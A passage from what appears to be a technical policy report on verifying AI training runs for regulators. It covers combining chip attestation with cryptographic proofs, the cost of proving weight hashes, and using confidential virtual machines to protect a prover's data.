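A domestic regulator that trusts the chip vendors and can inspect the building has good reason to start with attestation. Rival states have a stronger reason to accept the overhead of proofs, since each may suspect the other of controlling the vendor or tampering with the servers.

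### Combining hardware and proofs

A developer could attest the whole run and prove a random selection of steps. The attested program records a hash of every checkpoint and batch, and after training the regulator chooses which steps to have proved. If a developer used a stolen key to forge the record and 10% of the steps were false, 50 random proofs would have a 99.5% chance of exposing the forgery. The regulator no longer has to trust the vendor about the arithmetic in the proved steps, but it still relies on the vendor for the others and would probably miss a short burst of forbidden training.

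A developer could instead attest pre-training and prove every step of the final fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is short enough for proofs to be practical, and it is also the stage where trying many seeds or adding a few harmful documents is easiest. The regulator would still have to trust the vendor about the base model but not about the fine-tuning.

The proof must start from the exact weights that the attestation reported. If the report contains a SHA-256 hash, the prover must show that its committed weights have the same hash. For the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, this proof takes about 1.6 trillion constraints at Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of 7,500 per 64-byte block. At a million constraints per second, one GPU would need 19 days. If the report used BLAKE3, a faster hash function, Solberg's system would take about ten minutes to prove the hash at its reported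 speed, not counting the commitment to the proof's own data. A simpler solution is for the attested program to report the same commitment that the prover will use, so that no conversion is needed.

For a small model, the regulator could require both a full proof and an attestation of the same run. If both certificates contain the same commitments to D and the final weights, a developer has to forge the attestation and also defeat the proof to fake the result, so a stolen chip key or a bug in the verifier would not be enough on its own. The developer pays for both, and neither certificate reveals training done elsewhere.

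Trusted hardware can also protect a proof's secrets, and the regulator doesn't have to rely on the hardware for the result. A developer without enough GPUs could rent them and run the prover in a confidential virtual machine. The developer would trust the chip vendor to keep its data and weights private. If the chip's security failed, the cloud provider might steal the data and weights, but it still couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false training claim.
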